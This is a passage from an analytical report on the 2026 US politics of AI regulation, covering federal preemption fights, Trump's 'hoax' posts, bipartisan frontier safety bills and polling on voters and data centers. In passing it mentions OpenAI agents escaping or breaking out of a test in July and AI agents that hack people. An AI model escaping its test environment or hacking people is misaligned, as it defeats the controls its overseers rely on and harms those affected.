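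Congress has passed no preemption, so the state laws still stand. At a panel in Washington on December 1, the trade group's president, Matt Schruers, said that preemption "for its own sake" was not the goal and that companies wanted consistent rules. Fiefia, a Republican who wrote a frontier safety law and lost it to White House lobbying, spoke on the same panel. He said that states should keep control of subjects such as child safety and fraud, but that the federal government should handle catastrophic risks that cross state lines (Keith (2026), *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*).

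### September 2026

Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic on September 8 forced party leaders to address extinction. He took his warning to prime-time television. That weekend, the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and SpaceXAI called for collaboration to "pace the frontier" of AI development, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Democratic leaders panic and GOP divides as AI fears spread*. AI stocks fell around the world on Monday, September 14.

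Trump responded that day in a series of posts, calling the idea that AI would destroy humanity "a HOAX" and writing that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT." He was inconsistent about who was responsible. In one post he described a "SICK conspiracy" that only China was happy about, and in another he mocked Anthropic's Dario Amodei for pretending to be an angel. Truthout's *Describing Himself as a "Hoax Buster," Trump Dismisses Legitimate AI Concerns* reports that he compared the warnings to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments.

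He also blamed "Radical Left Dumocrats" and likened the "AI Hoax" to their "Global Warming Scam," according to *Americans want AI safety, Trump doesn't. Guess who's winning*, an opinion column in the Los Angeles Times. The comparison may have been his most consequential remark, because climate change is among the most partisan subjects in American politics and he was telling his supporters which side to take.

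Democratic leaders took the other side. Jeffries and Schumer called for urgent action, the Hindustan Times reported. At a fundraiser with Jeffries a few days earlier, Barack Obama had urged the party to put together a framework for AI and said the technology could be dangerous if the country did not "get on top of it." Hillary Clinton wanted a commission that would work as fast as the Covid vaccine program, for which she praised Trump. She said AI was becoming "too dangerous" for partisanship.

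These leaders agreed more on the urgency of the problem than on how to address it. On the day of Trump's posts, Obama, Kamala Harris and Nancy Pelosi endorsed Project Blueprint, an effort to rebuild the party's ties with the technology industry. Ron Conway, who also supported Leading the Future at the time, funds the project.

Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, defended Trump but did not go as far. He said that by "hoax" Trump meant only that "you're not all going to be dead in 10 years." Johnson warned that an emergency session to regulate AI would mean losing the race with China, and he thought companies should "self-police." He also said Congress had to protect both safety and innovation. His control of the House schedule mattered more than his statements, because no bill could reach the floor without him. The House adjourned that week until after the election.

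JD Vance and David Sacks were both content for AI companies to slow down as long as the government did not force them to. Vance said on September 15 that companies "building Frankenstein" should stop by themselves. Sacks, Trump's former AI czar, who still advised him, told executives that if they were scared enough to slow down, he supported their decision. But he accused them of wanting to form a cartel and of trying to replace liability for their products with a government approval process. Vance called the executives' pleas for regulation a "Trojan horse."

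### Republicans who disagreed with Trump

More than a dozen Republican lawmakers told MS NOW, a liberal news network, that they took the risks of AI seriously. Tillis, the one senator who had voted to keep the ban on state laws, said, "It's not a hoax." Senator Kevin Cramer of North Dakota called Trump's stance "the least popular position in America," according to Raw Story's *Republican makes 'unusually broad break with Trump' on doomsday risk* (2026). Senator John Kennedy of Louisiana worried about "The Terminator risk," meaning AI systems that no longer work for people. Representatives Ralph Norman and Jeff Van Drew, who usually side with Trump, also disagreed with him.

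A dozen is a small share of the about 270 Republicans who were in Congress, and those who agreed to talk were probably not typical. Saying that a danger is real is also easier than voting for a law. Still, Republicans seldom contradict Trump on the record seven weeks before an election, and few of the dozen repeated his word.

A larger group may be Republicans who distrust the companies. Cruz said the executives' warnings looked like "rent-seeking by giant companies" that wanted rules to keep out new competitors. Senator Rick Scott of Florida said businesses had often asked him for regulation when he was governor, and always for that reason. Raw Story's *'I'm not buying it'* (2026) reported that Senator Ted Budd of North Carolina wondered whether the companies were creating demand for security products they planned to sell. Wimbish and Dayen, writing from the left in *The American Prospect*,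 had made a similar accusation. Republicans who distrust the companies don't necessarily oppose safety rules, though. Cruz was negotiating a safety bill at the time.

Among Republicans, Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri has gone furthest in supporting AI regulation. He and Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, want developers to submit advanced models to the government for testing, and the Hindustan Times called their bill the toughest of the bipartisan bills. Hawley has another bill with Chris Murphy, also a Connecticut Democrat, that would let people sue the developers and operators of AI agents that hack them. Hawley's positions on AI are closer to those of Murphy or Elizabeth Warren than to Trump's.

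Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, spoke on September 15 at the Pro-Human Assembly in Washington, where Bernie Sanders also appeared. Both attacked technology "oligarchs" and called for urgent legislation to slow AI down. Bannon complained that anyone who did not want to accelerate AI was accused of supporting China, an accusation Trump had more or less made in writing the day before. Bannon holds no office, so his appearance is better evidence about conservative activists than about Republican leaders, but it suggests that AI populism can support a slowdown from the right as easily as from the left.

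Humans First, which calls itself a grassroots conservative organization, has been accused of being astroturf, a fake grassroots group funded by someone else. It campaigns mainly against data centers. Its chair, Amy Kremer, is a veteran of the Tea Party movement, and its spokesman, Chris Barron, spoke for Trump's campaign in 2016. Axios' *AI scrambles the political map* reported that conservative outlets have disavowed the group and that critics say it is aligned with the left. Liberals with anti-Trump signs came to its protests, and Barron defended their presence as a chance to convert them.

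The critics could be right, but a few liberal protesters are poor evidence. Proof would have to come from the group's funding, which Axios did not report on. A source familiar with the administration also said that nobody in Humans First had any influence in the White House. That may well be true, but a real conservative group could lack influence there too, especially one that opposes the president's policy.

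### The bills that both parties sponsor

The FRONTIER Act began with three Republican and three Democratic sponsors, LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) shows. It applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, and their duties grow with their size:

- Every frontier developer would publish a report on each new model and tell the Commerce Department about critical safety incidents.
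- Developers with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years would also publish and follow a safety plan, hire an independent auditor every year, and report catastrophic risks from models they use only internally.
- Those with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI spending would have to give a government-licensed verification organization continuing access to their unredacted records.

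These figures come from the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. The summary defines a critical safety incident more broadly than California does. It counts loss of control even if nobody is hurt, so the escape of OpenAI's agents in July would probably have qualified.

The licensed organizations would judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the expected benefits to outweigh it. These auditors could check whether a company has secured its model weights, but they have no special ability to decide how many medical discoveries would justify a small chance of a pandemic.

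The bill's strongest provision would let the commerce secretary issue an emergency order suspending a model's development, release or internal use, after finding in writing that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the secretary made a new finding. The company could demand a quick hearing, where the secretary would have to justify the order, and could then go to court. Violations would cost up to $10 million a day, and willful ones would be crimes.

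A commerce secretary serving a president who thinks the danger is a hoax might never use this power. State attorneys general who opt in could not suspend a model, but they could still enforce the bill's fines of up to $1 million a day for breaking its reporting and auditing rules.

In the Senate, Republican Majority Leader John Thune and Cruz negotiated a different bill with Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat. Thune said Congress could guard against the gravest threats "without in any way harming" America's position in the AI race, according to a Reuters story in Business Standard, *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe* (2026). The negotiators discussed letting the commerce secretary demand proof that developers were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm, and letting the government ask a court to block a dangerous model. These terms would have revived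 the duty of reasonable care that Newsom rejected when he vetoed SB 1047.

| Bill | What developers would have to do | Enforcement | Lead sponsors | Effect on state laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | Report on models and incidents; the largest would also need safety plans and outside checks | Fines, and temporary suspension by the commerce secretary | Obernolte (R), Trahan (D) | Blocks new duties on the same subjects; Trahan now wants a floor |
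| Senate negotiators' draft, not introduced by late September | Show reasonable precautions and accept government auditors | Court orders to stop a release | Thune (R), Cruz (R), Klobuchar (D) | Would block enforcement for certain risks |
| Hawley–Blumenthal bill | Submit advanced models for testing | A federal evaluation program | Hawley (R), Blumenthal (D) | Not a central feature |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Answer for hacking by their AI agents | Lawsuits | Hawley (R), Murphy (D) | Not a central feature |

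The Sanders–Casar ban on superintelligence has no comparable Republican support. But Crowell & Moring's November survey of pending legislation, *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), found that both parties supported bills requiring frontier developers to manage their risks.

A coalition ranging from Public Citizen to the conservative Institute for Family Studies wrote to Thune and Schumer on September 16. They asked for government-set standards, mandatory independent audits and federal minimum rules that would leave stricter state laws in place (Americans for Responsible Innovation, 2026). The Senate draft might have met the first two demands, but its preemption of state laws would not have met the third.

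The talks soon stalled. On September 10, Gold (2026) had reported in *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* that senators might introduce their bill within a week. By September 29, Cruz was saying that the two sides still had no agreement and that a committee could not take up the bill before the election. "I'm frustrated by that," he told Everett and Gold (2026) for *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*. Brad Carson of Public First thought a deal would require compromise on how easily the government could shut down a model, and on whether a bill should cover only catastrophic risks or also liability and children's use of chatbots. The second issue is the old problem of combining safety and accountability in one bill.

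The House bill has also become less bipartisan. In September, Obernolte hoped for a November committee hearing on a combined package and perhaps a December floor vote (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). But he has not endorsed Trahan's November changes, and she may go ahead without him (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Her new version would also require companies to disclose and audit recursive self-improvement. She has little reason to hurry, since Democrats will control the House in January and can then pass a bill there without Republican votes.

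Other members are still working across party lines. George Whitesides and Don Beyer, both Democrats, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, started an AI Safety and Innovation Caucus in November with more than two dozen House members. Celeste Maloy, a Utah Republican, has joined Beyer and Sara Jacobs on the outline of a separate safety bill.

### Trump after September

Trump's September posts calling the dangers of AI a hoax were a retreat in tone from what his own officials were doing. His administration had been taking those dangers more seriously, a change Bullock dates to April, when Anthropic announced its Mythos model, which was unusually good at hacking. On June 2 the White House issued an executive order asking companies for early access to their models, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan 'Great American AI Act' draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*.

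At the end of the month Trump met technology executives at the White House, where they signed a promise to police themselves. He called it "morally binding," according to Khaleej Times' *Trump names national intelligence chief to lead new White House AI task force* (2026). A company that broke the promise would face no penalty, so it is hard to know what it adds. On September 29 he signed an order renaming artificial intelligence "super intelligence," because he thought "artificial" made it sound fake. He also said he did not want to work with President Xi on governing the technology, according to LBC's *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force' to oversee AI policy* (2026). This was nearly the opposite of what Sanders, Khanna and Clinton had asked for.

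On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton told the Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high," and his instructions put American leadership first. But the task force also has 120 days to report on the risks of AI, including threats to biosecurity and water supplies. Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'* reported that its charter includes the question of whether the law should require AI companies to tell the government about breaches and attempts to get around safeguards. If Clayton recommends this and Trump agrees, the White House will have accepted part of what California's SB 53 already does. Trahan objected that Congress had not authorized the task force, and Josh Gottheimer wondered whether it would be more than public relations.

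Trump briefly softened again in November. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails," provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters. On November 19 he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management, but also that "we oppose any form of robust regulation," Bloomberg reported. The two statements are compatible if he would accept weak rules and reject strong ones. He no longer talked as if AI needed no management, but he had not endorsed any binding rule for frontier developers.

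### A divide between the parties or around the White House?

In September 2026, the top Democrats in Congress wanted a federal law, but Republican leaders disagreed with each other. The president and the Speaker did not want one, while Thune, the most powerful Republican in the Senate, was trying to write one. Neither chamber had held a floor vote on rules for frontier developers, so nobody can say how the rest of the members would divide.

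The main divide on AI safety is between the White House, usually supported by House Republican leaders, and most other politicians who have taken a clear position. Many Republicans in Congress have not taken one. The divide is similar in the states. Illinois passed its audit law with almost no opposition from either party, and the White House had to step in to stop a Republican's bill in Utah. The parties may be further apart on preemption, but Trump's most effective opponents on that issue have included Republican governors and legislators.

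Republicans have risked little by dissenting so far, because Johnson and the legislative calendar kept any bill from reaching the floor. They lose that protection in January, when Democrats will hold 56 Senate seats and at least 259 House seats. A safety bill that every Democrat supported would then need four Republican senators to overcome a filibuster. If Trump vetoed it, an override would take 11 Republican senators and up to 31 House Republicans. Tillis, who contradicted Trump as bluntly as anyone, is retiring from the Senate and will not be there to vote.

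## Do voters split by party on AI, and does it decide their votes?

Most Republican voters agreed with the Republicans in Congress who contradicted Trump in September. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey of 3,526 registered voters in early October, 80% of Democrats and 61% of Republicans supported stricter government regulation of AI (Reuters, *Most US voters say Trump, Congress don't take AI risks seriously*). But politicians can still ignore these views if they don't decide how people vote.

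### Where Democratic and Republican voters differ

In June 2025 the two parties' voters were almost equally worried about AI in daily life, according to a Pew Research Center survey whose figures GZERO Media cited. More specific questions in the fall of 2026 produced wider gaps between the parties.

In late September, 76% of Democrats and 54% of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, according to Labow's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026). The survey of 2,140 adults was by AP-NORC, a partnership between the Associated Press and a research institute at the University of Chicago. Republicans were almost evenly divided over whether AI was good or bad for society in an October ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos poll, according to The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers*. In a Quinnipiac University poll, majorities of voters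 in both parties opposed building a data center in their own community, according to WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026).

*Trump and AI* (2026), an online poll of 1,007 likely voters, found the smallest gap of the fall. The document doesn't name a pollster, so its figures deserve less weight than the others.

| View | Source | Democrats | Republicans | Gap in points |
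|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI (June 2025) | GZERO Media | 51% | 50% | 1 |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI* | 80% | 73% | 7 |
| AI is bad for society | The Pulse of NH | 63% | 47% | 16 |
| AI carries a high risk of human extinction | The Pulse of NH | 40% | 24% | 16 |
| The government should regulate AI more strictly | Reuters | 80% | 61% | 19 |
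| AI is developing too quickly | Labow | 76% | 54% | 22 |
| The country should limit data center construction | Reuters | 69% | 43% | 26 |
| AI carries a high risk of increasing inequality | The Pulse of NH | 66% | 36% | 30 |
| Opposed to a data center in their own community | WSHU | 85% | 55% | 30 |

Voters have sorted by party on AI, but only weakly. In a group with equal numbers of Democrats and Republicans, you would guess a person's party correctly 50% of the time by chance. Knowing their answer to a survey question adds half the gap between the parties' answers to that 50%, so knowing their view of stricter AI regulation raises your accuracy to 59.5%. Opinion of Trump predicts party much better. *As the 2026 Midterms Approach, Economy Is Front and Center* (Daniller, Cerda and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center report, found that 69% of Republicans and 6% of Democrats approved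 of the president in July, so knowing whether a person approved would make your guess right about 81% of the time.

The gaps tend to be widest on subjects that divided the parties long before AI did, such as inequality. The clearest evidence is the AP-NORC survey on what the government's AI priorities should be. Similar shares of Democrats and Republicans gave high priority to keeping AI under human control, protecting workers and promoting innovation. They disagreed about limiting environmental harm and about competition with other countries. About eight in ten adults gave high priority to human control, which is close to the central aim of AI safety. The survey is fairly good evidence that voters are less divided over AI safety than over some related issues.

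Extinction is a partial exception, since Democrats are considerably more likely than Republicans to see a high risk of it. The share of Americans who fear extinction depends heavily on how the question is worded. In the ABC poll, 33% of adults saw a "high risk" of it. In the Reuters/Ipsos survey, 62% of voters said AI could get out of control and put humankind's future at risk. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 73% of people were concerned about a threat to human survival. Someone who thinks the chance of catastrophe is 5% could consistently answer no to the first question and yes to the other two.

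Support for regulation is also easy to express when a question mentions no tradeoff. In the same Quinnipiac poll, 86% supported independent safety standards for AI companies. A smaller Reuters/Ipsos poll of 1,277 adults, which ended on September 20, asked the harder question of whether it was more important to develop AI safely and responsibly or to stay ahead of the rest of the world. According to The Straits Times' *Three in four Americans say AI firms not doing enough*, 73% chose safety and 23% chose staying ahead.

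The same poll found less support for slowing AI down: 55% said a slowdown would be good, 13% said it would be bad, and about a third were unsure or did not answer. The uncertain third matters to both sides because the industry has not yet campaigned for long on its best argument against a slowdown, that China would get ahead. AP-NORC found that people in both parties want the government to promote innovation, which suggests that many people expect to have both safety and rapid progress.

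### Did Republicans follow Trump?

If voters take their positions from party leaders, Republicans should have become less worried after Trump's "hoax" posts of September 14. *Trump and AI* reports a survey of voters taken over the next two days. Among Republicans, 77% approved of Trump's performance as president, but only 40% approved of his handling of AI policy, while 18% disapproved and 42% were not sure. Many Republicans had therefore not yet connected their opinion of the president with AI.

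The poll also asked whether Trump put safety or innovation first. Among Republicans, 42% said innovation and 28% said safety. Since 73% of Republicans put safety first themselves, at least 15% must have done so while believing that Trump put innovation first (73 + 42 − 100 = 15). The real figure is probably higher, but the published totals only establish the minimum.

Surveys over the next three weeks found little sign that Republican voters had accepted the word "hoax." Most wanted stricter regulation and thought AI was moving too fast. A third of Republican voters told Reuters/Ipsos that Trump's administration was not taking the risks of AI seriously enough, or not seriously at all.

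National opinion had not moved toward Trump either. The 62% who feared a loss of control in October roughly matched the share in August 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *Artificial Intelligence Issue Favors Democrats* found that 64% of 1,074 likely voters thought the government needed to regulate AI, up from 61% in March, a change within sampling error. Only 26% wanted to leave AI to the free market.

The national figure can stay the same while the parties move apart, though. If 62% of each party's voters had feared a loss of control in 2025, and the share had since risen to 72% among Democrats and fallen to 52% among Republicans, the average would still be 62%. A proper test of Trump's influence would compare each party's answers to the same question before and after his posts. The 1-point gap between the parties in June 2025 and the 22-point gap in September 2026 don't provide that test, because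 the first concerns whether people are more concerned than excited about AI and the second whether they think it is developing too quickly.

Three weeks is also a short time for voters to follow a leader, since they took years to do so on abortion. Republicans who heard "hoax" in September also heard Republican senators say the opposite, which would have weakened the message. The polls are good evidence that Trump did not immediately reverse his supporters' views, but much weaker evidence of what several years of the same message would do.

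### Which party do voters trust on AI?

Neither party had a clear advantage on AI before the election. In Pew's July survey, 51% of adults said they agreed with neither party on AI policy, while 24% agreed with the Republicans and 21% with the Democrats. Pew asked the same question about many other issues, and far fewer adults agreed with neither party on those: 33% on the budget deficit, 24% on abortion and 21% on immigration.

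Only 9% of adults strongly agreed with the Republicans on AI policy and 8% with the Democrats, while 47% strongly agreed with one party or the other on abortion. Few voters in July were therefore attached to a party because of its position on AI. This is understandable, since both parties' leaders were still arguing with their own members about what that position was.

AP-NORC found something similar after the September controversy. When it asked which party would do a better job of handling AI, 23% said the Democrats, 21% said the Republicans and 39% said neither. Pew had asked about agreement with the parties' policies, so the difference between its 51% and AP-NORC's 39% doesn't show that voters were making up their minds. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026), a September report by the progressive polling project Navigator Research, also found that many Americans trusted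 neither party on AI and data centers.

Two other pollsters saw a Democratic advantage. Rasmussen called it "significant." In Quinnipiac University Poll's *Generic Ballot For Control Of U.S. House* (2026), analyst Tim Malloy said independents were siding with Democrats on AI and other subjects, although a vast majority of independents disapproved of the job Democrats were doing in Congress.

Part of the explanation may be how easily each question let people reject both parties. Voters who trust neither party but have to pick one will often pick the party that is out of power, especially when the president is unpopular. Trump's approval had fallen to 30% by then, according to Pew Research Center's *With Americans in a Sour Mood, Democratic Voters Are More Engaged* (2026). His approval on AI was similar, at 31% in the AP-NORC survey, which suggests that many people were answering from their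 general opinion of him. A Democratic lead that rests on dislike of Trump could help the party in one election, but issue ownership has to last beyond his presidency.

### Four ways to measure salience

Pollsters have several ways to find out how much an issue matters, and each produces a different number for AI.

Pew asked half of its July sample, 1,793 adults, to say in their own words what one issue they would most like to hear their local candidates for Congress talk about. Two percent named technology, including AI. Answering this way takes some effort, though, and 27% gave no answer or said they did not know.

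Pew gave the other half of the sample a list of five issues and an "other" option. The economy's share was 47% in this half, compared with 27% in the first, and health care's was 19%, compared with 4%. AI was not on the list, and too few people wrote it in for Pew to report a separate figure. The two halves were similar and answered in the same week, so nearly all of the difference must have come from the question format.

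In May, Navigator Research's *Congressional Battleground Issues Survey* (2026) asked 1,500 likely voters in competitive House districts which one of 23 issues Congress should make a top priority. Inflation and the cost of living got 16%, government corruption got 15%, and AI got 1%. When Navigator added people's second choices, AI rose to 2%.

Rating questions ask about each issue separately, so a voter can call all of them important. *Economy Is Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (Hartig, 2026) reported that 44% of registered voters in Pew's October survey said AI was very important to their vote for Congress. But AI ranked 11th among the 16 issues listed, and the economy ranked first, with 84%.

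Data centers were a major factor for over half of voters in November, though not the most important one, according to CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026). The NBC exit poll, which grouped AI with data centers, found a similar share, 56%.

| Method | Source and date | Respondents | What they answered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open question | Daniller and colleagues, July | 1,793 adults | The one issue they most wanted candidates to discuss | 2% named technology or AI |
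| Forced choice | Navigator Research, May | 1,500 likely voters in competitive districts | The most important issue for Congress to make a top priority | 1% chose AI |
| Rating | Hartig, September 28 to October 4 | 3,917 registered voters | How important each issue was to their vote | 44% called AI very important |
| Exit poll | CBS News, November | Thousands of voters nationwide | Whether data centers were a factor in their vote | A major factor for over half |

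### How 1% and 44% can both be right

The simplest reason these numbers do not conflict is that a voter can consider many issues very important but can have only one top priority. Take 100 voters, of whom 44 call AI very important. Suppose each of those 44 gives the same rating to eight of the 16 issues on Pew's list (the eight is invented) and then has to choose one of the eight. If they chose at random, AI would be the top priority of

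44 ÷ 8 = 5.5 voters.

Real voters do not choose at random. Most people who are very worried about AI are also very worried about the economy, and when they have to pick one, they usually pick the economy. A list that splits the economy into inflation, jobs, taxes and housing gives them even more alternatives to AI. The 5.5% could easily fall to 1% or 2% without anyone changing their mind about AI.

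Exit polls produce high numbers because their questions are even less demanding. Voters can call any number of issues a "major factor" without ranking them. The CBS question was also about data centers, which are visible, local and associated with electric bills. Someone who voted against a data center may have no opinion about whether frontier developers should report safety incidents. Neither exit poll therefore measures the salience of AI safety in the strict sense.

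Navigator's May survey also differed in timing and respondents, since it took place two months before OpenAI's agents broke out of a test and covered only competitive districts. By September, 16% of Americans named AI as a policy priority in a national Navigator survey, more than double the share in December, though AI remained far behind the cost of living and jobs. The September survey did not repeat May's forced-choice question, so the rise from 1% to 16% is not a real trend. The increase since December is a better measure because Navigator presented it as a comparison over time.

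Politicians cannot safely ignore an issue just because few voters pick it in a forced choice. Abortion, education and housing also got 1% each in Navigator's survey, and gun violence rounded to zero. Yet a Democrat who voted to ban abortion would face consequences, partly because voters who rarely name abortion first would still refuse to support a candidate who was on the wrong side of it. None of the four methods directly measures whether many voters would now reject a candidate over AI in the same way.

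Even 1% can matter in a close race. If AI is the top issue for 1% of voters, who would otherwise divide evenly, a candidate who wins all of them gains half a percentage point and her opponent loses half a point. The margin between them changes by one point, which was the size of Valerie Foushee's victory over Nida Allam in North Carolina. (The national figure tells us little about Democratic primary voters in Durham, who may care more about AI or less.)

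### Did AI change anyone's vote?

CBS News found that most voters who opposed a local data center backed Democratic candidates. That result would be likely even if data centers had changed no votes, because Quinnipiac found that 85% of Democrats oppose local data centers, compared with 55% of Republicans. At those rates, a group of 50 Democrats and 50 Republicans would include about 43 Democratic opponents and 27 Republican ones. If everyone voted for their own party, 61% of the opponents would vote Democratic.

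Republicans who opposed local data centers are the more useful group to look at, because their opinion conflicted with their party loyalty. CBS News reported that most Republicans did not want a data center in their area, but predominantly voted for Republican candidates anyway. So for most of them, the issue did not outweigh party. A few may have switched, which could be enough to change the result in a close state, but the published exit poll results do not separate them from Republicans who switched for other reasons.

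Voters had many reasons besides AI to vote against Republicans. The AP Voter Poll, a survey of about 80,000 voters in all 50 states (PBS News, *AP Voter Poll*, 2026), found that roughly four in ten meant their vote for Congress as opposition to Trump. About two-thirds said the president's policies had made the economy worse, and about eight in ten of those voters backed Democrats, according to IBTimes UK's *About Four in 10 Republican Voters Say Congress Isn't Doing Enough*. They also blamed Trump for tariffs, the war in Iran and high prices. Given these grievances, Democrats would probably have gained many seats even if nobody had mentioned AI.

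Quinnipiac tried to measure AI's effect by asking voters to choose between two kinds of candidate. 71% preferred the one who supported stricter guardrails over one whom Malloy described to WSHU as "more go, go, go." This is good evidence about which position voters like but weak evidence about how they would vote, because the question described the candidates only by their views on AI. In a real election, voters also know the candidates' parties and their views on prices, immigration and Trump.

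A survey experiment could better measure whether AI affects votes. Researchers would describe the same candidate to two randomly chosen groups of voters, giving her party and her views on several subjects, but tell only one group that she wants mandatory safety tests for frontier AI. If, to use made-up numbers, 46% of that group and 44% of the other would vote for her, her position on AI gains her about two points. That would help in a close race, but it is very different from 71%. The researchers could also vary her party to find out whether Republicans like safety rules less when a Democrat proposes them.

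An experiment like this would show whether the candidate's position could change votes under favorable conditions. It would not measure the effect of a long campaign, in which opponents attack that position and super PACs spend millions on advertisements about something else.

### Background music or a new issue?

Noah Daponte-Smith, an analyst at the consulting firm Eurasia Group, predicted in March that AI would be "background music" in the 2026 campaign. He expected it to amplify worries about the economy but not to dominate the campaign by itself, GZERO Media reported. On this view, much of the backlash against AI is anger about electric bills and jobs, and it would weaken if prices fell and employers were hiring.

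The polls mostly support his claim for 2026. The economy was the leading issue for both parties' voters in October, and AI was in the lower half of Pew's list. Americans also have mixed feelings about AI. A majority told Navigator they use it at least once a day. In the ABC poll, 57% said AI was bad for society, but only 49% said it was bad for them personally. Navigator found that data centers were overwhelmingly unpopular, but that result may overstate the strength of a movement against AI, since most people use it daily.

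Fear of AI does not necessarily make it a priority for voters either. In the October Reuters/Ipsos survey, 84% of voters saw AI as a threat to American workers, while 60% said the same of illegal immigration. Yet in Navigator's May survey, 7% of voters in competitive districts chose immigration as their top priority, and 1% chose AI. Voters have had decades to connect immigration with particular politicians and policies but much less time to do so with AI, and half of them did not agree with either party about AI.

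If AI affects votes mainly through the economy, though, salience questions will understate its influence. A voter who blames data centers for her electric bill may tell a pollster that her main concern is the cost of living, which won't be counted as concern about AI. The number of such voters is limited, since only 16% of respondents in Navigator's survey chose utilities as one of the two costs that troubled them most, well behind groceries and gasoline. Some of them must have blamed the power company or the weather. Polls may miss more voters who worry about AI but name jobs as their main concern. In a July Pew survey, 49% of adults were very concerned about AI's role in the economy, slightly more than the 44% who were very concerned about people being unable to find jobs.

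The case for AI as a new political issue rests more on the trend than on the issue's present size. The bipartisan support for regulation that David Shor pointed out in Denver is not recent. The share of voters who feared that AI could escape control barely changed between August 2025 and October 2026, and support for regulation rose only slightly between March and September. Attention to the subject grew much faster, at least by Navigator's measure. AI therefore became a campaign issue because events gave voters who had disliked it for some time a reason to think about it more often, not because millions of people changed their minds.

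Public attention to AI depends on events, so it can fade. In September, 69% of adults told Reuters/Ipsos that they had followed the news of AI companies calling for a slowdown. A year without a dangerous incident might move AI back down the list, while a serious accident or a wave of layoffs could move it well above 11th. Younger people may keep attention on AI in any case. In the ABC poll, 65% of adults under 30 said AI was bad for society, compared with 53% of those aged 40 and older.

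AI already matters more to Democratic voters than to Republican voters. In Pew's October survey, 54% of those supporting Democratic candidates called it very important to their vote, against 34% of those supporting Republicans. That 20-point gap is about as large as the gap on regulation itself. A Republican politician who votes against safety rules therefore disagrees with most Republican voters, but only about a third of them consider the subject very important. A Democrat who does the same takes a greater risk, and is more likely to face it in a primary. Democratic voters are also more united than the factions competing for their support. They overwhelmingly want stricter rules, but the polls show far less about whether they would prefer an audit law, a tax on AI companies or a ban on superintelligence.

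## Did campaigning against data centers and AI companies win elections?

Candidates who wanted to win over people worried about AI mostly campaigned against data centers. In the 2026 elections, campaigns spent more than $380 million on television advertisements that mentioned data centers, and Democrats outspent Republicans on the subject by more than three to one, according to ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026). Democrats then won both chambers of Congress, but they had several other advantages that year, so it is hard to tell how much campaigning against data centers contributed.

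### Why data centers?

Ordinary people have few ways to influence what a company does with a frontier model, but they can try to block the local permits a data center needs. Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that this made data centers an outlet for wider worries about AI. Candidates could also fit data centers into their existing message about the cost of living. In a Reuters/Ipsos survey that Brookings cites, 77% of people worried that data centers would raise their electricity rates, and only 14% were willing to live close to one.

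Water and land matter most in the countryside, where developers look for large sites. *Data center controversies have transformed midterms. Here's where different groups stand* (Levy, 2026) describes conservative ranchers and farmers joining left-leaning environmental groups because both worry about drought and shrinking farmland. Some opponents also object to projects going ahead without local consent. In New Mexico, an environmental group challenged the well permits for a $165 billion complex that Oracle and OpenAI are building, and accused the state of ignoring its own public-notice rules. Local members of the building trades unions often go to council meetings to defend the projects against complaints, which executives rarely do.

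Some researchers think people who oppose data centers are really objecting to AI. Maura Austin, a behavioral scientist at the University of Virginia, believes people are "channeling" their fear of losing jobs into data centers, according to WVTF's *UVA study says fears about data centers aren't really about data centers* (2026). Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026) reported that Milltown Partners, a consulting firm that advises AI labs, found that only a small fraction of opponents live near a data center. In August, the London polling firm Public First (not Brad Carson's network) surveyed 2,007 adults with ITIF, a technology policy think tank. Most supported data centers built for online banking or video streaming, though those data centers also use electricity and water.

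If people objected only to the drawbacks of living near a data center, a large enough payment should change their minds. In October, Trump suggested that companies pay their neighbors a "dividend." A poll of 2,500 registered voters that month asked what one-time payment they would accept. A majority refused any amount, and the median among the rest was about $10,000, according to Heatmap's *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026). When a developer offered residents of Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, $10,000 each, they compared it to a bribe. Real offers may still do somewhat better than the poll suggests, because people who refuse a hypothetical payment give up no money. Austin found that payments raised support more than anything else she tested, though not by enough.

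### Polls that repeated the same question

Opposition grew quickly in every poll series that repeated a question. Embold Research polls voters for Heatmap Pro, the research arm of a climate news outlet. It found them evenly divided in September 2025 and heavily opposed in an August 2026 survey of 2,045 voters, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026). *Is America Getting Over Its Data Center Panic?* (2026), a conservative column in Townhall, reports a slight decline in opposition in October. Politico's *Poll* (2026) measures views on a data center within three miles of home, and BTW Media reported its July results. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ views of data centers have turned more negative* (2026) covers views on particular harms.

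| Pollster | View | First result | Later results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embold Research for Heatmap Pro | Opposed to a data center nearby | 42% (September 2025) | 75% (August 2026), 71% (October 2026) |
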